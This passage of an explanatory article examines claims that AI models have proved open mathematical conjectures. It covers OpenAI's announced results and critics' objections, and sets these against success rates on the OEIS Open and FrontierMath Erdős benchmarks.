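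Some of the proofs are also poorly written, which makes them harder to check if they haven't been formalised. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw cited other mathematicians better than before.

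OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 families are about 9 per cent of that number, but this is not a success rate either. OpenAI published only results it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems, and some of the published results may be wrong. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specialised that the model had probably proposed them itself. Success would be easier if the model could choose its questions after finding answers than if it worked from a list fixed in advance. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

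Three more claims followed on 26 October, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI released its model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem. The third claim was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of modern physics, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. OpenAI kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Other mathematicians therefore cannot check it, and it does not yet count as a verified result.

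### OEIS Open

A benchmark with a fixed list of open problems shows failures as well as successes. The conjectures in OEIS Open come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini select 500 from a collection of 2,649 and formalise them in Lean. Adamczewski used the 492 that remained after eight were excluded for technical reasons.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, or 30 per cent, with a limit of $50 for each. GPT-5.5 resolved 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved the most, 44 per cent. Successful solutions by the first three models cost between $6 and $10 on average, excluding the money spent on failures.

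One of the conjectures concerns the remainders when the squares 1², 2², …, n² are divided by n. For n = 7 the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14. In 2025 Aspen Meissner conjectured that the sum never exceeds (n² − 1)/2, rounded down, which is 24 for n = 7. Testing individual values could not prove this for every n. A model proved it for $86 using advanced methods from number theory, and Lean verified the proof.

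Other solutions depended on computation. Zhi-Wei Sun had conjectured in 2015 that a certain equation has exactly one solution in positive whole numbers k and m only when n is 1, 4 or 6:

n = π(k(k + 1)) + π(m(m + 1)/2)

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x. A model found that n = 51,156 also has exactly one solution, k = 16 and m = 1,119, for which the two prime counts are 58 and 51,098. To prove that no other pair works, it wrote a program to count primes, proved the program correct and ran it on every remaining possibility. The result is new, but it required a systematic search more than a new mathematical idea.

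The models made these attempts without human guidance or internet access, and their training data ended before DeepMind published its solutions to some of the same conjectures. Giving them 476,000 mathematics papers to search did not improve their scores. This makes it unlikely that they depended on looking up an overlooked solution, though they could still have known solutions from training.

The main limitation is that many of the conjectures may have remained open because few people had tried them. Gemini had instructions to avoid famous problems, and one mathematician, Sun, proposed 37 per cent of the conjectures in the benchmark. Nearly half concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no references or links.

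Some formal statements may also differ from the original conjectures. Comparator, the second checker Adamczewski used, exposed five defective statements, but it would not detect an ordinary mistranslation. People reviewed the 44 conjectures that DeepMind's system resolved and found no mistranslations, but Adamczewski didn't review the rest. He expects that at least some are wrong and that wrong statements are easier to settle, so 30 per cent may overstate the share of the intended conjectures that Opus resolved.

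### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom chose much harder problems for FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom went through the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and selected those that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each problem's solution had to be worthy of a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system translated some of the statements into Lean, and Bloom reviewed them. Most of the others came from an existing public collection.

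The benchmark has 68 formal conjectures from 65 problems. Three of the conjectures concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so there is one conjecture for each number. Proving one would disprove the other two.

The researchers tested five models, giving each one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

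The low score partly reflects how Bloom chose the problems. AI systems had already solved the unit-distance problem and several other famous Erdős problems, so the benchmark could not include them. A model must also write its solution in Lean. If a correct argument depends on published theorems that nobody has yet formalised, the model must prove those theorems in Lean too, which can take more work than finding the argument. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the scores may therefore substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

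An earlier test by Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a wider range of Erdős problems. Their system attempted all 353 statements that volunteers and researchers had formalised at the time and resolved nine, or 2.5 per cent. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine came from seven problems, only four of which the system had unambiguously solved. For one of the others, the system disproved the statement under one definition of "density" and proved it under a second, but the statement remains open under a third.

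### From single proofs to success rates

GPT-6 Astra's 3 per cent could be consistent with the ten results that an earlier version produced for about $200 each, because a model that solved 3 per cent of the problems it tried would produce about ten solutions from 330 attempts. OpenAI hasn't said how many problems it tried in August. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a similar criticism by the mathematician Terence Tao, who said of AI results in general that "Successes are announced and failures are not."

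The benchmarks avoid this problem, but each result applies only to its own list of conjectures. The rates of 30 per cent on neglected questions about integer sequences and 3 per cent on famous Erdős problems are compatible, and neither can be used to predict the chance of solving a problem in another field. The models also had different budgets, so the difference between the rates does not reflect difficulty alone.

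If language models can only repeat proofs from their training text, they can never produce a valid proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. One such proof refutes the claim that they can only repeat, however many attempts failed before it. The unit-distance result is strong evidence against the claim because experts had worked on the problem for decades and then checked the solution. OEIS Open has less famous examples but clearer evidence that the models worked without human guidance.

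These proofs do not refute the weaker claim that models succeed by combining methods they have already seen. To refute it, someone would have to show that the key idea in a proof had no precursor in the training text. Outsiders cannot search that text, and mathematicians found the precursors of the sphere-packing and soficity proofs only after OpenAI announced the results.
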